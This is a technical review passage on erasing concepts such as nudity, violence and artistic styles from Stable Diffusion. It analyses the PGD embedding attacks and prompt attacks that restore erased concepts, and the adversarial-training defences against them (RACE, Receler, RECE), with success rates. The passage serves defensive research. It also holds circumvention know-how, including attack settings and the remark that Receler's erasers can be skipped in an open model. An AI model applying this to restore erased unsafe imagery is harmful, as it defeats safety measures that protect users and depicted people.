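If these perturbations only partly capture the concept, a defender trains the model against a weaker attack than it may face later. Yin and colleagues found signs of this in their own defence, S-GRACE, which uses a single sample and adds a term that keeps the embedding close to the concept's meaning. Without that term, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on the finished model rose from 12.68% to 73.94%. They also tested CCE, an attack that draws many samples. It restored nudity in 71.13% of cases for RACE and 57.75% for AdvUnlearn, but only 5.63% for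 STEREO, a defence that trains on embeddings found by CCE. STEREO's low rate may be due as much to training on the attack used to test it as to better sampling.

### Whether the model still knows the concept

When a learned embedding restores an erased concept, the model's weights may still retain what is needed to draw it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) uses textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk to test for this. The paper distinguishes avoidance from removal. In avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the network to the concept, although the network could still draw it. In removal, the network has become unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input.

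But an embedding may also supply a description that the model lacked. Zhang and colleagues note that CCE's learned embeddings can represent objects absent from the model's training data. An embedding optimised on photos of churches might therefore combine stone walls, a tower and pointed windows, which nobody tried to erase. The resulting image would look like a recovered church even if the model's specific knowledge of churches had been erased.

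Attacks differ in how much information they can add to a prompt. Zhang and colleagues let UnlearnDiffAtk add three tokens when it attacks an object or a style, which allows about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ combinations, or 47 bits. One freely chosen token embedding, stored as 768 numbers of 16 bits each, has 12,288 bits. Recovering a concept with three ordinary tokens is therefore better evidence that the model retained it than recovering it with a freely chosen embedding, though even three words can describe an object such as a building with a steeple.

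A direct test would compare the erased model with one trained from scratch on data without churches. If textual inversion produced churches just as easily in both, its success on the erased model would be little evidence of what erasure had left behind. Lu and colleagues instead compared several erased versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and added probes that do not optimise an input. In one, the original model runs the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model completes the picture. In another, the erased model runs on the ordinary prompt, with extra random noise added after every denoising step. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, averaged over ten objects and three art styles. The last column gives the corresponding share for unrelated concepts.

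| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | Completing a picture | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

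RECE is a fast method that edits the weights directly. Task Vector trains the network to draw the concept, then shifts the weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent trains the network to make the concept less likely.

The added-noise probe gives the best evidence that ESD leaves knowledge of the concept in the model. It raised ESD-u's rate from 1.0% to 27.7% using the ordinary prompt, so no optimised vector could have supplied a description of the concept. Part of the increase comes from selection, because Lu and colleagues ran the probe several times and kept the picture with the highest CLIP score for the concept. But gradient ascent reached only 2.7% with the same selection, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

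For other methods, the results depend on the probe. STEREO withstood textual inversion but often completed the concept in pictures that the original model had started. Task Vector withstood both of these tests but could fill in a masked part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* recognisably. In the last two tests, the partial picture supplies information, much as a learned embedding can, so a network may continue the surrounding brushstrokes without any separate knowledge of Van Gogh.

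A failed attack is also ambiguous, because a network that has become worse at following text in general will respond less to a learned embedding, whether or not it has lost its knowledge of the erased concept. Gradient ascent resisted textual inversion almost completely, but the classifier recognised only 52.2% of its pictures of unrelated concepts, compared with 70.4% for ESD-u.

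## Projected gradient descent inside an epsilon ball

The gradient of the denoising loss gives the direction in which to change each number in an embedding to bring back an erased concept. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses a step size α to control how far the embedding moves at each step, and a limit ε to cap its total distance from the starting point. Researchers developed PGD for image classifiers, where ε has a clear meaning that it lacks in a text embedding.

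### Origins in image classification

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They took a picture x with its correct label y, computed the gradient of the classifier's loss J for every pixel value, and added

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, and the sign function turns each positive number into +1 and each negative number into −1. Every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. A change of this kind, too small to see, altered the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photo. A maxout network, another type of classifier, got 89.4% of the pictures changed this way wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

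They attributed this to neural networks behaving almost linearly. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights w₁ to w_n, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|). This sum grows with the number of inputs, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one. The same arithmetic applies to a text embedding with 59,136 numbers if the denoising network responds roughly linearly to small changes.

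A single step is fast but crude. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of about 63% to 69% for FGSM on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, with ε from 2 to 32. The error rate changed little over this sixteenfold increase in ε, which suggests that a single step gains little from a larger limit.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe a stronger attack that takes several shorter steps:

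x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + α sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_k, y)) ).

Π is the projection that moves a picture that has left the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it. This procedure is PGD, and FGSM corresponds to a single step of it. Madry and colleagues use PGD as the inner attack of adversarial training. The attack changes the picture to raise the loss, and the training then changes the weights to lower it.

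### What changes when the input is an embedding

Limiting the change to each pixel keeps a picture looking the same, which anyone can check by eye. If two pictures look alike but a classifier labels them differently, the classifier has made a mistake. There is no such visual check for a text embedding, because nobody looks at it. An attacker who runs an open model also has nothing to gain from keeping the change small. The limit matters mainly to the defender, because it sets the region around the concept's embedding where the defender searches for attacks during training.

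The pixel values of an 8-bit image must also stay between 0 and 255, and attack programs clip any value that leaves this range (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). An embedding has no such range and does not have to match any prompt, so a program that runs PGD on it only has to enforce the ε limit.

The direction of the search changes too. Attacks on classifiers often push a picture away from its correct label, whereas an attack on an erased model pulls the output towards a chosen concept. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the FGSM formula for both cases:

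x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) to move away from the correct label y,

x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t)) to move towards a target t.

The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss. An attack can add the gradient's sign to make the correct label fit worse, or subtract it to make a target label fit better. An attack on a model with an erased concept, such as churches, subtracts the sign because it aims to lower the denoising loss for that concept. Adding the sign would lead the search to embeddings at which the model is even worse at denoising churches.

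The update in RACE, a defence by Kim and colleagues, also lowers the loss, despite the plus sign in their formula, δ + α sign(∇(−L)). The minus sign inside the gradient reverses the step, so the update equals δ − α sign(∇L).

### The algorithm step by step

Let L(δ) be the denoising loss when the denoising network receives c + δ. The network's weights stay fixed during the search. In RACE, the noisy latent and the timestep also stay the same, and the search runs as follows:

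1. Draw every number in δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Run the denoising network with c + δ, compute the loss, and backpropagate to get the gradient g with respect to δ.
3. Replace δ with δ − α sign(g).
4. Clip every number in δ to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Go back to the second step until the chosen number of steps is complete, then return the last δ.

The random start gives a defender some variety in the perturbations used for training. The denoising loss of a large network can have many local minima, and searches from different starts may end in different ones. If every search began at δ = 0, training would be more likely to reuse the same few perturbations.

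The sign in the update follows from the shape of the allowed set. For a short step s, the loss changes by approximately

L(δ + s) − L(δ) ≈ g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … + g_n s_n.

If no number may move by more than α in one step, each term is lowest when s_i has size α and the opposite sign to g_i, so s = −α sign(g). The expected fall in the loss is α times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. A number with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large one.

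If the limit applies to the length of the whole step instead, the best choice is to move straight down the gradient, s = −α g / ‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the length of g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Numbers with larger gradients then move further. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* lists this version as the Fast Gradient L₂ method.

Both versions discard the overall size of the gradient. Multiplying the loss by a thousand would leave their steps unchanged, but would make the steps of plain gradient descent, δ − αg, a thousand times longer. This is useful for attacking a diffusion model because the size of the gradient can vary between timesteps and latents, while a step of 0.025 always moves each number by 0.025.

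The projection also depends on how the researchers measure the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its numbers. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a cube, and the projection clips each number separately:

Π(δ)_i = min(max(δ_i, −ε), ε).

The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length ‖δ‖₂. An ℓ2 ball is round, and the projection shortens the whole vector if it is too long:

Π(δ) = δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂).

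For example, the perturbation δ = (0.12, −0.05) lies outside both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls of radius ε = 0.1, because its largest entry is 0.12 and its length is 0.13. The ℓ∞ projection gives (0.1, −0.05), leaving the second entry unchanged. The ℓ2 projection multiplies both entries by 0.1/0.13 and gives (0.092, −0.038).

### A worked example

Two numbers are enough to follow the search by hand. Suppose that the loss is

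L(δ) = (δ₁ − 0.3)² + (δ₂ + 0.04)²,

with RACE's settings of ε = 0.1 and α = 0.025 under the ℓ∞ norm. The lowest point overall is (0.3, −0.04), where the loss is zero, but it lies outside the ball. Inside the ball, the best point is (0.1, −0.04), with a loss of 0.04. The gradient is (2(δ₁ − 0.3), 2(δ₂ + 0.04)), and the random start happens to be (0.02, 0).

| Step | Gradient before the step | δ before clipping | δ after clipping | Loss |
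|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (0.02, 0) | 0.0800 |
| 1 | (−0.56, 0.08) | (0.045, −0.025) | (0.045, −0.025) | 0.0653 |
| 2 | (−0.51, 0.03) | (0.07, −0.05) | (0.07, −0.05) | 0.0530 |
| 3 | (−0.46, −0.02) | (0.095, −0.025) | (0.095, −0.025) | 0.0423 |
| 4 | (−0.41, 0.03) | (0.12, −0.05) | (0.1, −0.05) | 0.0401 |

Each step raises δ₁ by 0.025. The fourth step takes it to 0.12, and clipping returns it to 0.1. It will stay there because its gradient still points out of the ball.

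The best value of δ₂, −0.04, is inside the ball, but the steps are too long to land on it. Instead, δ₂ reaches −0.05, goes back to −0.025 and then returns to −0.05. A fifth step would take δ to (0.1, −0.025) and raise the loss slightly, to 0.0402, and a sixth would undo that, so more steps of the same size would never bring δ₂ closer to −0.04. Shorter steps would reduce the oscillation, and a program could also keep the best δ it has found instead of the last one.

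FGSM with a single step of 0.1 from the same start gives (0.12, −0.1), which is clipped to (0.1, −0.1). The loss there is 0.0436, which is 0.0036 above the minimum, compared with 0.0001 for PGD. FGSM gets δ₁ right but moves δ₂ well past its best value, because it changes both numbers by the same amount and has no later step to correct the overshoot. PGD needs four gradients instead of one, and in a diffusion model each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through the denoising network.

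This loss is smooth and convex, with a single minimum, so PGD will end up near the best value in the ball. PGD has no such guarantee on the loss of a denoising network, so it may fail to find a perturbation that restores a concept even if one exists inside the ball.

The settings also determine how much of the ball a search can reach. Each number in the perturbation needs 2ε/α steps of length α to cross from one side of the ball to the other. RACE needs eight steps to cross and takes ten, so any number can reach either side from any random start.

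### What ε means for a text embedding

An ε of 0.1 allows a perturbation with a large ℓ2 length. If each of the n numbers changes by the full ε, the length is ε√n. With n = 59,136, that is 0.1 × 243.2, or about 24.3. The random start has a typical length of about 14 before any optimisation.

The norm therefore matters as much as the value of ε. An ℓ2 limit of 0.1 would restrict the length of the whole perturbation to 0.1, or about 0.0004 per number if spread evenly. An ℓ2 limit of 24.3 would contain RACE's entire cube, but would also permit much more concentrated changes, such as moving a single number by 24.3 and leaving the rest unchanged. Under RACE's ℓ∞ limit, each of the 77 vectors in c can change by a length of at most 2.8, however little the others change.

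For a short prompt, most of that allowance belongs to positions without words. If the prompt is just "church" and the word takes up one token, 75 of the 77 vectors, and so 97% of the numbers that PGD may change, come from end markers. Most of the perturbation therefore acts on these vectors, which also carry some of the word's meaning, rather than on the vector at the position of "church".

Whether 24.3 is a large change depends on the size of the numbers in c. If their root-mean-square size is r, then c has length r√n, and the longest perturbation in RACE's ball is 0.1/r times as long as c. That is a tenth of the length of c if r is 1, and half if r is 0.2. Kim and colleagues don't give a typical size for these numbers, so readers can't convert ε into a percentage of c's length from the paper alone. Anyone with the public text encoder could measure r, but the ratio would apply only to that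 encoder, because other encoders may produce outputs on a different scale.

The distance from c to the embeddings of other prompts would be a more useful measure for judging the size of the ball than the length of c. A defender would like the ball around "church" to contain every embedding that brings churches back and none that belongs to "castle" or "barn". The embedding of another prompt lies inside the ball only if each of its 59,136 numbers is within 0.1 of the corresponding number in c, so a single larger difference puts even a close synonym outside. Adding a word in front of "church" changes the vectors at all later positions, so an attack prompt that contains the word "church" may also lie outside. Training on perturbations inside the ball can still help against such prompts, but only if the network generalises beyond the region PGD searched.

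### How Kim and colleagues chose their settings

In a supplementary study, Kim and colleagues ran their attack with three values of ε and either 10 or 20 steps. The table shows the attack success rate for five of the seven concepts they tested.

| Concept | ε = 0.05, 10 steps | ε = 0.1, 10 steps | ε = 0.2, 10 steps | ε = 0.05, 20 steps | ε = 0.1, 20 steps | ε = 0.2, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
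| Van Gogh | 88% | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% | 94% |
| Nudity | 94% | 96% | 99% | 94% | 99% | 97% |
| Church | 70% | 86% | 90% | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Parachute | 60% | 68% | 88% | 56% | 76% | 90% |
| Golf ball | 74% | 82% | 96% | 32% | 56% | 74% |

The paper labels these models RACE, but its text treats a higher success rate as better. The figures therefore most likely measure the attack's strength against ESD models before adversarial training, and the comparisons below assume that they do.

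The golf ball figures are suspicious. Doubling the number of steps should not make an attack much weaker, but the rate at ε = 0.1 falls from 82% to 56%. The three golf ball figures for 10 steps are also identical to the three church figures for 20 steps, so a copying error is likely.

With 10 steps, the average over the six concepts other than golf balls is 83% at ε = 0.05, 89% at ε = 0.1 and 94% at ε = 0.2. Doubling the steps to 20 at ε = 0.1 raises the average to 91% but nearly doubles the time each search takes, which supports the choice of 10.

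The case for ε = 0.1 is weaker. Kim and colleagues describe ε = 0.2 as only marginally stronger, which is true for Van Gogh and nudity, but for parachutes the rate with 10 steps rises from 68% to 88%. They say they stopped at 0.1 because training on a stronger attack might upset the balance between robustness and image quality. That is plausible, since a larger ball is more likely to include embeddings of concepts that the model should keep. But the study gives no image-quality scores for any of the three values of ε. It measures only attack strength, which favours a larger ε.

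Even the smallest ball contains many perturbations that undo the erasure. With ε = 0.05 and 10 steps, the attack matched or beat UnlearnDiffAtk, which has to produce text, on all seven concepts for ESD models. The difference was especially large for Van Gogh, at 88% compared with 36%. ESD apparently changed the network's behaviour at the embedding of the concept's name but in little of the space around it.

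The study has no control with random perturbations of the same size. Some concepts might return when c moves in any direction away from the point at which ESD trained the network. A row with zero attack steps, leaving only the random start, would have separated that effect from the effect of the gradient steps.

### Searches with and without a ball

Papers on robust erasure use the symbols δ and ε for different things. The table compares the searches in three defences with a test of a fourth, PromptSafe, from its own paper.

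| Search | What it changes | Stated limit | Steps | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Text embedding c | ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | 10 sign steps of ε/4 = 0.025 | Clips to ±ε |
| AdvUnlearn | Token embedding of a prefix | Number of changed tokens | 30 steps of 0.001 | None in the algorithm |
| S-GRACE | Token embeddings, starting with a random prefix | None, but a penalty for changing the meaning | 10 gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.001 | None |
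| PromptSafe's test | Predicted noise during the defence's training | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 20 steps of 0.1 | Part of PGD |

RACE is the only one of the four that uses PGD in an ε ball around the text embedding that the denoising network reads.

In AdvUnlearn, Zhang and colleagues write the limit on changed tokens as ‖c′ − c‖₀ ≤ ε, so ε is a whole number. Setting ε = 1 restricts the attack to one position but lets the vector there take any value. Their notation for the altered prompt, c + δ, can mislead because the plus sign means attaching the prefix δ to the front of the prompt.

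The algorithm in their appendix starts from a random prefix vector and runs either the full number of steps or, in a faster variant, a single FGSM step. Neither version includes a projection, so the search is gradient descent with a restriction on where the change may occur, rather than PGD inside an ε ball.

The number and size of the steps still limit how far AdvUnlearn's search can go. If each of the 30 steps moves every number by 0.001, no number ends up more than 0.03 from its starting value, and the vector of 768 numbers moves a Euclidean distance of at most 0.83. But Zhang and colleagues specify the sign function only for the one-step variant and describe the longer search as gradient descent. With plain gradient steps, the distance would depend on the size of the gradients. In both cases, the search stays near a random starting vector with no particular connection to the concept,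 while RACE's search stays near the embedding of the concept's name.

Yin and colleagues use plain gradient steps in S-GRACE and control the search with a penalty. They minimise

‖n − Φ_θ(z_t, t, c_adv)‖² + λ [1 − sim(T(c_tar), T(c_adv))],

where c_tar holds the token embeddings of the concept's name, c_adv holds the altered ones, T is the original text encoder, and sim is the cosine of the angle between its two outputs. The penalty is zero when the outputs point in the same direction and reaches its maximum of 2λ when they point in opposite directions. The search can therefore move as far as it likes if the fall in the denoising loss outweighs the penalty. The cosine also ignores length, so making an output vector longer without turning it costs nothing.

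This penalty requires choosing λ instead of the size of ε, and Yin and colleagues measured how that choice affects finished models. For nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was 12.68% at λ = 0.1, far below its rate without the penalty, but rose to 37.32% at λ = 0.5. Yin and colleagues conclude that too strong a penalty makes the embeddings worse, presumably because it ties them to the concept's name at the expense of lowering the denoising loss. The best size for an ε ball may also lie between two extremes, but the evidence for that is only indirect, since it comes from three settings for one concept and a different kind of restriction.

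The same difference in method affects their comparison of searches with different numbers of samples. The single-sample version, which they present as RACE's approach, optimises token embeddings with plain gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.0005 and does not clip, so the comparison does not measure the quality of the perturbations that RACE's own PGD finds.

*PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does use PGD with an ℓ∞ limit. It puts a learned vector in front of the user's prompt to steer the model away from unsafe content, and a small network called a gate adjusts the vector's strength to the prompt's estimated risk. During the vector's training, *PromptSafe* uses PGD, with the settings in the table, to perturb the predicted noise. The ε of 0.3 therefore limits changes to a noise prediction and can't be meaningfully compared with RACE's 0.1. It can be compared with the standard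 deviation of the noise that Stable Diffusion learns to predict, which is 1.

In another test, Jing and colleagues applied PGD to the text embedding that the gate reads, a single vector summarising the whole prompt. They again used an ℓ∞ limit but did not report ε, the step size or the number of steps. They wanted the gate to misjudge the prompt, so the search increased the gate's classification error, which requires the plus sign of the original FGSM. Both tests weakened the defence, but neither searched for a text embedding that would make the denoising network draw a particular concept.

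## Training the denoising network against perturbed embeddings

ESD trains the denoising network only on the embedding of the concept's name, and PGD can find nearby perturbations that bring the concept back. At each step, adversarial training finds a perturbation that brings the concept back in the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the perturbation no longer does so. Kim and colleagues apply adversarial training to ESD in their defence RACE.

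### Two nested problems

The attack is the inner problem. For the current weights θ, it looks for the perturbation that best restores the concept:

δ*(θ) = argmin ‖n − Φ_θ(z_t, t, c + δ)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The outer problem is to find weights for which even this perturbation gives the response that ESD wants:

minimise over θ: E[ ‖Φ_θ(z_t, t, c + δ*(θ)) − y‖² ],

where y is the ESD target. The best perturbation depends on the weights, and the best weights depend on the perturbation, so the program alternates between the two problems.

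In adversarial training for image classifiers, the attack raises the same loss that the training lowers. RACE uses two different losses. Its attack searches with the denoising loss, which favours perturbations that restore the concept, while its training uses the ESD target. If the attack instead looked for the perturbation that takes the network furthest from the ESD target, it could find one whose prediction is far from the target but has nothing to do with churches. In the earlier example, the target for one entry of the latent was −0.1, and the original network predicted 0.5 for "church". A prediction of 5 would be much further from the target, but it would probably just spoil the picture.

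### RACE step by step

Training starts from a finished ESD model. Each step of RACE's algorithm does the following:

1. Draw random noise n, and a timestep t between 1 and 1,000.
2. Draw a random starting perturbation δ inside the ε ball.
3. Denoise n under the concept's prompt until timestep t, which gives the noisy latent z_t.
4. Run PGD on δ to lower the denoising loss at z_t, with the weights fixed.
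5. Keep δ fixed and change the weights to lower the RACE loss.

The RACE loss is

L_RACE = ‖Φ_θ(z_t, t, c + δ) − ( Φ₀(z_t, t) − η [Φ₀(z_t, t, c) − Φ₀(z_t, t)] )‖²,

where Φ₀ is the frozen original network and η is 1, as in ESD. Suppose that the ESD model predicts −0.1 at c, as intended, but 0.5 at c + δ. The loss for that entry is (0.5 + 0.1)² = 0.36, and the weight update pushes the prediction at c + δ down towards −0.1.

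The update treats δ as a constant, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation works best. The next step therefore runs a new search on the updated network, with a new latent and timestep. Kim and colleagues train for 3,000 steps to erase a style or explicit content and 2,000 to erase an object, at ESD's learning rate of 0.00001. Like ESD, the method uses no extra prompts, so the loss has no term to protect other concepts.

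### Why the target keeps the original embedding

Only the network in training receives c + δ. The frozen original network still receives c, so every perturbation has the same target for a given latent and timestep. If the original network also received c + δ, the target would move with the perturbation. In the example, the original network predicts 0.2 without a prompt. If it predicted 0.9 at c + δ, the target would be 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, and if it predicted 0.1, the target would be 0.3. PGD chose δ for its effect on the erased network, so the original network may respond to c + δ with something other than a church. Training would then steer the model away from that content.

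Kim and colleagues compared the two versions on nudity. The finished model had an ASR of 0.08 on ordinary prompts and an FID of 33.12 when both networks received c + δ, and 0.05 and 25.16 when only the trained network did. If the test used their usual 142 prompts, the ASRs correspond to about 11 and 7 pictures, so the better image quality is the main evidence for the fixed target.

They describe the training as "mapping the ε-neighborhood of the concept embedding to its null representation", meaning that the network should respond to every embedding in the ball as if the concept were absent. "Null" is loose here, because the target equals the prediction for an empty prompt only when η = 0. With η = 1, the target lies on the opposite side of that prediction from the concept, so in the example it is −0.1 instead of 0.2.

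The training also covers only part of the neighbourhood. Each step corrects the network at one point, and a few thousand points cannot fill a cube with 59,136 dimensions. The network improves at the other points only if its response changes smoothly between them and the trained points. The loss no longer evaluates the trained network at c itself, so preserving the original erasure depends on the same kind of generalisation.

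### Results under attack

The table compares ESD models before and after RACE, using ASR as a fraction between 0 and 1 and FID on 5,000 everyday captions.

| Erased concept | P4D, ESD | P4D, RACE | UnlearnDiffAtk, ESD | UnlearnDiffAtk, RACE | FID, ESD | FID, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 19.16 | 20.65 |
| Nudity | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 18.88 | 25.16 |
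| Violence | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 21.55 | 28.71 |
| Illegal acts | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 21.50 | 24.87 |
| Church | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 19.68 | 23.92 |
| Golf ball | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 20.64 | 25.38 |
| Parachute | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 19.72 | 26.42 |

RACE lowered the success rate of both attacks for every concept, but only Van Gogh came close to full protection. UnlearnDiffAtk still restored nudity for 47% of its prompts and churches for 38%. The fall from 0.16 to 0.06 for golf balls is less certain than it looks. All the rates for objects and for Van Gogh are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 prompts per concept, so the fall would be a difference of five pictures.

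Both attacks produce text prompts whose embeddings may lie outside the ball that RACE trains on, so the lower success rates suggest that the protection extends somewhat beyond it. It is unclear how well RACE protects against perturbations inside the ball, because the success rates in the study of ε and step counts were most likely measured on ESD models. If so, the paper does not test PGD on a finished RACE model.

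ASR fell least for violence and illegal acts. Kim and colleagues suspect that these keywords describe the test pictures poorly. They generated pictures from the test prompts with the original model and used CLIP scores to measure how well each keyword matched them. The scores were 0.658 for "nudity", 0.533 for "violence" and 0.526 for "illegal act", the same order as the falls in ASR. Three concepts are little evidence, but the explanation makes sense, because training within a ball around the embedding of "violence" helps little if the prompts that lead to violent pictures have embeddings far away from it. ESD, which trains on the same keywords, also did worse on these two concepts before any attack, with ASRs of 0.27 and 0.29, compared with 0.14 for nudity.

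The choice of detector adds some doubt, because the only one the paper names for explicit content is NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts. The paper doesn't explain how NudeNet would recognise violence or an illegal act.

### The cost in image quality

For nudity, RACE raised the FID from 18.88 to 25.16 and lowered the CLIP score from 0.7931 to 0.7452. It did much less harm when erasing Van Gogh, where the FID rose by 1.49 and the CLIP score improved slightly.

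Kim and colleagues also tested whether the models could still draw other classes of object. With "church" erased, a classifier recognised 57% of the pictures of other classes from the ESD model and 53% from the RACE model. The share fell from 45% with ESD to 35% with RACE when golf balls were erased, and from 57% to 41% when parachutes were erased. Kim and colleagues call the decline slight, but in the parachute test RACE's share was more than a quarter lower than ESD's.

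They offer two explanations for the loss of quality. The first is that changing layers other than cross-attention may do more damage. Following ESD's guidelines, they fine-tune mainly the cross-attention layers to erase a style and the other layers to erase anything else. The second is that related concepts may overlap inside the model, so that training on a whole neighbourhood also changes nearby concepts. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the choice of layers always varies with the type of concept. Erasing "church" through the cross-attention layers alone would help tell them apart.

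Longer training could be a third cause of the increase in FID. RACE adds 2,000 or 3,000 weight updates to a finished ESD model, and the paper has no control that continues ESD for the same number of steps without perturbing the embeddings.

Two variants of RACE are meant to shift the balance. One adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights, λ‖θ − θ₀‖₁ with λ = 0.1, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The other erases the concept along with the three terms closest to it in CLIP's embedding space. The table shows the results for nudity.

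| Model | Ordinary prompts | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.7931 | 18.88 |
| RACE | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.7452 | 25.16 |
| RACE with weight penalty | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.7593 | 24.42 |
| RACE with added keywords | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.7201 | 30.97 |

The weight penalty is a poor trade-off because it removes almost half of the protection RACE gained against UnlearnDiffAtk and reverses only about an eighth of the increase in FID. The added keywords help against ordinary prompts and P4D, but they make little difference against UnlearnDiffAtk and raise the FID by another 5.81. Neither variant includes a retain set, which would directly train the model to preserve its outputs for harmless prompts.

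### Adding a small module instead of changing the weights

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) combined erasure with a search for adversarial embeddings before RACE did. It leaves the U-Net's weights unchanged and adds a small network, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer. Each eraser computes a correction that the model adds to the layer's output. The erasers have 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net, and their training objective is the ESD loss.

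Receler's attack appends learned vectors to the embedding of the concept's name and optimises them to make the model with erasers predict the same noise as the original model does for the concept. Training alternates between updating these vectors and updating the erasers. RACE lets every number in the text embedding change slightly, whereas Receler leaves the concept's embedding unchanged and sets no explicit limit on the vectors it adds.

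Receler also restricts where in the picture an eraser may act. The cross-attention weights for the concept's tokens show which parts of the picture respond to the word. A threshold turns them into a mask M, which is 1 where the concept appears and 0 elsewhere. The training then penalises any correction outside the mask:

L_Reg = (1/L) Σ_l ‖o_l ⊙ (1 − M)‖²,

where o_l is the output of the eraser at layer l, L is the number of layers, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry after the program has resized the mask to fit the layer. If the prompt describes a car in front of a house, an eraser for cars can change the area of the car freely but pays a penalty for changing the house.

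Huang and colleagues tested these parts on ten classes of everyday objects. They used prompts that ChatGPT had paraphrased, often removing the class name, and counted the images in which a detector found the class.

| Training | Pictures showing the erased class | Pictures showing other requested classes |
|---|---|---|
| ESD loss on the whole model | 39.4% | 75.2% |
| Erasers only | 34.9% | 77.4% |
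| Erasers and mask | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| Erasers and attack | 20.9% | 76.2% |
| Erasers, mask and attack | 17.6% | 82.1% |

Training against the attack made the model slightly worse at drawing other classes when the mask was not used, and better when it was. The trade-off that Kim and colleagues found may therefore depend on how the training limits side effects. But this comparison used paraphrases, which are a much weaker test than optimised prompts.

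Huang and colleagues attacked the complete method. P4D restored the erased object in 13.7% of pictures and nudity in 31.2%, compared with 48.1% and 54.3% for ESD. Ring-A-Bell restored nudity in only 1.1% of pictures but violence in 59.2%, so violence was again harder to erase.

The researchers remove several concepts at once by averaging the outputs of separately trained erasers. The original U-Net remains intact, so someone who downloads the model can edit the code to skip the erasers and get the original model back. Receler therefore suits a hosted service better than an open release. Kim and colleagues object that Receler's adversarial training is tied to the added layers, while theirs works with the network's existing weights.

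Concept Pinpoint Eraser (CPE), by Lee, Lim and colleagues, uses a residual attention gate, according to the title Yin and colleagues cite. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) classifies CPE as a method that acts during generation and Receler as one that fine-tunes the model. If the gate leaves the original weights unchanged, it has the same drawback on an open model as Receler's erasers.

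### Finding the embedding with a formula

RACE and Receler find their attacks by gradient descent through the denoising network. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces that search with a formula. Its method, RECE, builds on UCE and changes only the matrices that turn text embeddings into the keys and values of cross-attention. These matrices make up 2.23% of the U-Net's parameters.

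UCE gives the concept to be erased, c_i, the keys and values of a harmless destination, c_i*, such as the embedding of an empty prompt. For each matrix W, it minimises

Σ_i ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + λ₁ Σ_j ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖² + λ₂ ‖W − W_old‖²,

where the c_j are concepts to preserve. The loss is quadratic in W, so setting its gradient to zero gives the best matrix directly:

W = W_old (Σ_i c_i* c_iᵀ + R) (Σ_i c_i c_iᵀ + R)⁻¹, with R = λ₁ Σ_j c_j c_jᵀ + λ₂ I.

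I is the identity matrix. The λ₂ term keeps the new matrix close to the old one and, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) points out, guarantees that the inverse exists. That paper's method, SPACE, also edits the cross-attention matrices with repeated closed-form updates but makes them sparse.

After the edit, RECE looks for an embedding c′ that produces the same keys and values in the edited model as the concept's name did in the original. It minimises

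Σ_k ‖W_k,new c′ − W_k,old c‖² + λ‖c′‖²,

where k runs over all the key and value matrices. Setting the gradient with respect to c′ to zero gives

c′ = (λI + Σ_k W_k,newᵀ W_k,new)⁻¹ (Σ_k W_k,newᵀ W_k,old) c.

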